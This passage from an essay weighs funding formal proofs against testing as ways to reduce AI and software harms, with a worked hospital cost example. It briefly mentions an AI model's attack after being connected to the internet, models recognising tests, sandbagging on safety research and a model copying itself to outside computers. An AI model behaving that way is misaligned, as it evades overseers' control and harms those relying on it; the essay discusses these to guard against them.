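Casper and colleagues also point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. To prevent similar incidents, money might be best spent getting companies to adopt those methods, which neither a proof-finding tool nor a new evaluation would do.

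### What cheaper proofs would change

Some researchers would put proof first. Tegmark and Omohundro hold the strongest version of this view, that proof is the only path to controllable AI. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a formal methods specialist's account of working with a fleet of AI agents, makes a more practical case. It reports that proofs sped up the work, because without them there was no good way to rely on code written at that pace. The paper does not claim that other researchers would have the same experience.

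On this view, cheaper proofs should spread from small libraries to whole products, and then to machines that act in the physical world. Verified code should also begin to replace neural networks where possible. Proofs have started to spread in this way, but there is much less sign of verified code replacing neural networks.

Others would put testing and alignment research first. They expect easily produced proofs to improve ordinary software a great deal but leave the most serious risk mostly unchanged, because that risk comes from what a model does with access it is supposed to have. The attack by Claude Mythos 5 fits this view, since UK AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and even a flawless proof that the network obeyed its settings would not have stopped the attack. NIST likewise recommends continuous monitoring and updating over a one-time guarantee. If this position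 is right, serious incidents will continue even at companies whose software is fully verified.

A third group would prove properties of the infrastructure and test the models that run on it. One example is Keystone, an ARIA-funded project that aims to build software with machine-checked guarantees to serve language models, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). Many customers' requests share the same processor, and a fault could let one customer see another's data, such as patient records that a hospital sends to a supplier's model. The requirement that customers' data stay separate is fairly easy to state without reference to what the model writes.

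RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for running models behind strict partitions, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction and formally verified protocols between the parts. The researchers think organisations could build such centres with proven technology. They recommend the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connections and fixed software would make them impractical for most other customers.

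This third position predicts that proofs that take little effort will first close the routes that nobody meant to leave open. The remaining incidents should then mostly come through channels that people open on purpose, such as the hospital agent's email. Anthropic's hacking incidents partly support this position, because a verified barrier could have kept the misconfigured evaluations off the real internet. A simple test, such as trying to load an outside website before the evaluations started, could have done the same.

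The proofs of 2026 fit this position best so far. They cover software with clear boundaries, such as libraries and encryption, and nobody has proved a comparable result about a whole language model. The strongest evidence for putting proof first would be a verified gatekeeper that ran something like a power grid for a year and prevented failures that good engineers using ordinary tests would have missed.

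How much AI can help with verification may depend on alignment. People still have to judge whether a specification is right, and AI agents will increasingly help to write it. Ammann lists the reliability and alignment of those agents among the programme's open questions. Spending on alignment could therefore also make proofs more useful.

### A way to decide

For each way a system could cause harm, a funder can ask how much another pound spent on proof or testing would reduce the expected loss. The funder then doesn't have to choose between these positions in general.

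For a proof, a rough estimate is

saving = L × c × r.

L is the expected loss per year, c is the share of that loss that the specification covers, and r is the probability that the proof succeeds and its assumptions hold. "Proof" here includes building or repairing the software until the proof succeeds. Proving a gateway correct would not reduce leaks if it already worked perfectly, though the hospital might then trust the agent with more.

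For testing, the estimate is

saving = L × f × a × s,

where f is the probability that the tests find a fault, a is the probability that someone acts on it, and s is the share of the loss that this action removes. If a is zero, the tests save nothing, however many faults they find.

Suppose the hospital has £100,000, and each project costs £50,000. All the numbers here are invented. The hospital assumes that r is 0.9 for every proof, that it would act on every fault, and that doing so would remove half the loss.

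| Harm | Expected loss per year | Share covered by a proof | Chance that tests find a fault | Saving from proof | Saving from tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emails a record number to an outside address | £200,000 | 80% | 30% | £144,000 | £30,000 |
| The agent reveals an illness in ordinary words | £300,000 | 5% | 60% | £13,500 | £90,000 |
| An attacker breaks in through the library that unpacks attachments | £400,000 | 60% | 20% | £216,000 | £40,000 |

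On these figures, the hospital should buy the proofs about the library and the gateway. But thousands of organisations use the same library, so somebody else may well prove it correct. If that would happen two months later anyway, the hospital's money buys only two months of extra protection. The saving falls to

£216,000 × 2/12 = £36,000,

which is less than the project costs. The hospital should then prove the gateway and test for disclosures in ordinary words.

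If the delay is nine months instead of two and nothing else changes, the proof about the library saves £162,000, and the best plan is again to buy two proofs and no tests. The best plan changes at a delay of five months, where the proof about the library and the tests for disclosures each save £90,000. With the two-month delay, halving the expected loss from record numbers would not change the plan. The hospital should therefore spend its time finding out whether anyone is already verifying the library, and need not argue much about the expected loss from record numbers.

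If every proof were free, the hospital in the example would use all three, but the one about disclosures in ordinary words would still save only £13,500, because its specification covers 5 per cent of the problem.

The estimates need updating after each round of spending. If the first 10,000 tests find no disclosures, another 10,000 with the same result would halve the upper bound on the failure rate, from 3 to 1.5 in 10,000. If the managers would keep using the agent at either figure, the second batch is useful only because it might find a leak. It is less likely to find one than the first batch was, so the money may do more good elsewhere.

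A laboratory would have much more trouble filling in the table. It may know the cost of an hour without service, but estimates of the expected loss from a catastrophe can easily differ by a factor of 50, which makes comparisons between harms unreliable. But L cancels out when the laboratory compares a proof and tests for the same harm, so people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree on how to guard against it.

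To stop a model copying itself to outside computers, a proved limit on outgoing data is probably worth more than tests, which the model may recognise. Nobody can yet specify what it means for a model to deliberately do poor work on safety research, so tests are worth more for that risk, though the laboratory may also need to limit how much it relies on the model's research.

In a table like this, the choice of harms matters as much as the numbers. A harm that nobody listed gets no weight, so a funder should keep some money for open-ended searches. These searches are nearly always tests, because a proof needs a specification, and somebody has to think of a problem before writing a specification that rules it out.

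Where the numbers are very uncertain, a small project can be worth funding for what funders can learn from it. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of code in the Linux kernel with AI help, much faster than people could by hand. The code sets up connections for WireGuard, which encrypts internet traffic. If the attempt fails, the team will document where the tools fell short. Either result would give other funders a better estimate of r.

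### Work that would happen anyway

ARIA's decision in 2025 rested, in effect, on its expectation that the laboratories would develop the abilities it wanted almost as soon as its own team could. The same reasoning may now apply to parts of formal verification. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already produce large proofs about widely used software, and Alcides Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several companies entering the field. Harmonic uses an AI agent to verify software and hardware, SF-Tensor is working on proofs about programs for Nvidia's graphics processors, and &Truth plans to prove that AI-written software is correct.

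Philanthropists might therefore achieve little by paying only for more proofs about popular libraries. The forum post *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, written after several philanthropic organisations asked for advice, warns against paying a few companies to generate verified replacements for open-source software. Much of what such software is supposed to do is recorded only in old emails and bug reports, so an AI agent would not have a full specification to prove the software against. The post recommends formal methods as a defence against hacking and does not claim that they solve AI safety in general.

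The author would rather fund things that companies have less reason to provide, such as training for engineers around the world, specifications that many projects can reuse, and help for the makers of software used by small banks and hospitals. Adam Chlipala, a formal methods researcher, replies that university groups already train people for this work very well, and that uncertain funding in the United States gives philanthropists an opportunity to support them.

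Another suggestion is to pay people who find bugs in the verification tools themselves. The author used an AI model to look for faults that would let a tool accept something false, and reports confirmed faults in four well-known tools, including Rocq, which checked Claude's proofs about open-source libraries. Of the tools named, only ACL2 had none. Such rewards seem an especially good use of money because a single fault in a checker could undermine many proofs, and each company that relies on the checker can hope that another will pay to find it.

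The difficulty of writing specifications is more contested. A commenter on the post argued that it exaggerates this difficulty, because it is easy to state that no program in a sandbox can write to a file outside it. That is true, and funders should look for boundaries of this kind, but a sandbox can't limit how the hospital's emails affect the people who receive them.

Funders should ask the same question about testing. Laboratories already test their models before release, partly because customers and governments expect it, and companies such as Irregular sell them red-teaming. Funding more tests of the same kind may duplicate work the laboratories would pay for themselves. Laboratories have less reason to pay an outsider who may publish an unwelcome conclusion, as METR did about Anthropic's monitoring. Independent evaluators need funding that doesn't depend on the laboratory's approval.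 They also need access, which only the laboratory can give.

Unlike outside funders, laboratories control the software around their models and decide when to release them. They can install a verified limit on outgoing data without waiting for anyone else. They can also make their tests more useful with almost no extra work by deciding before an evaluation which results would delay a release.
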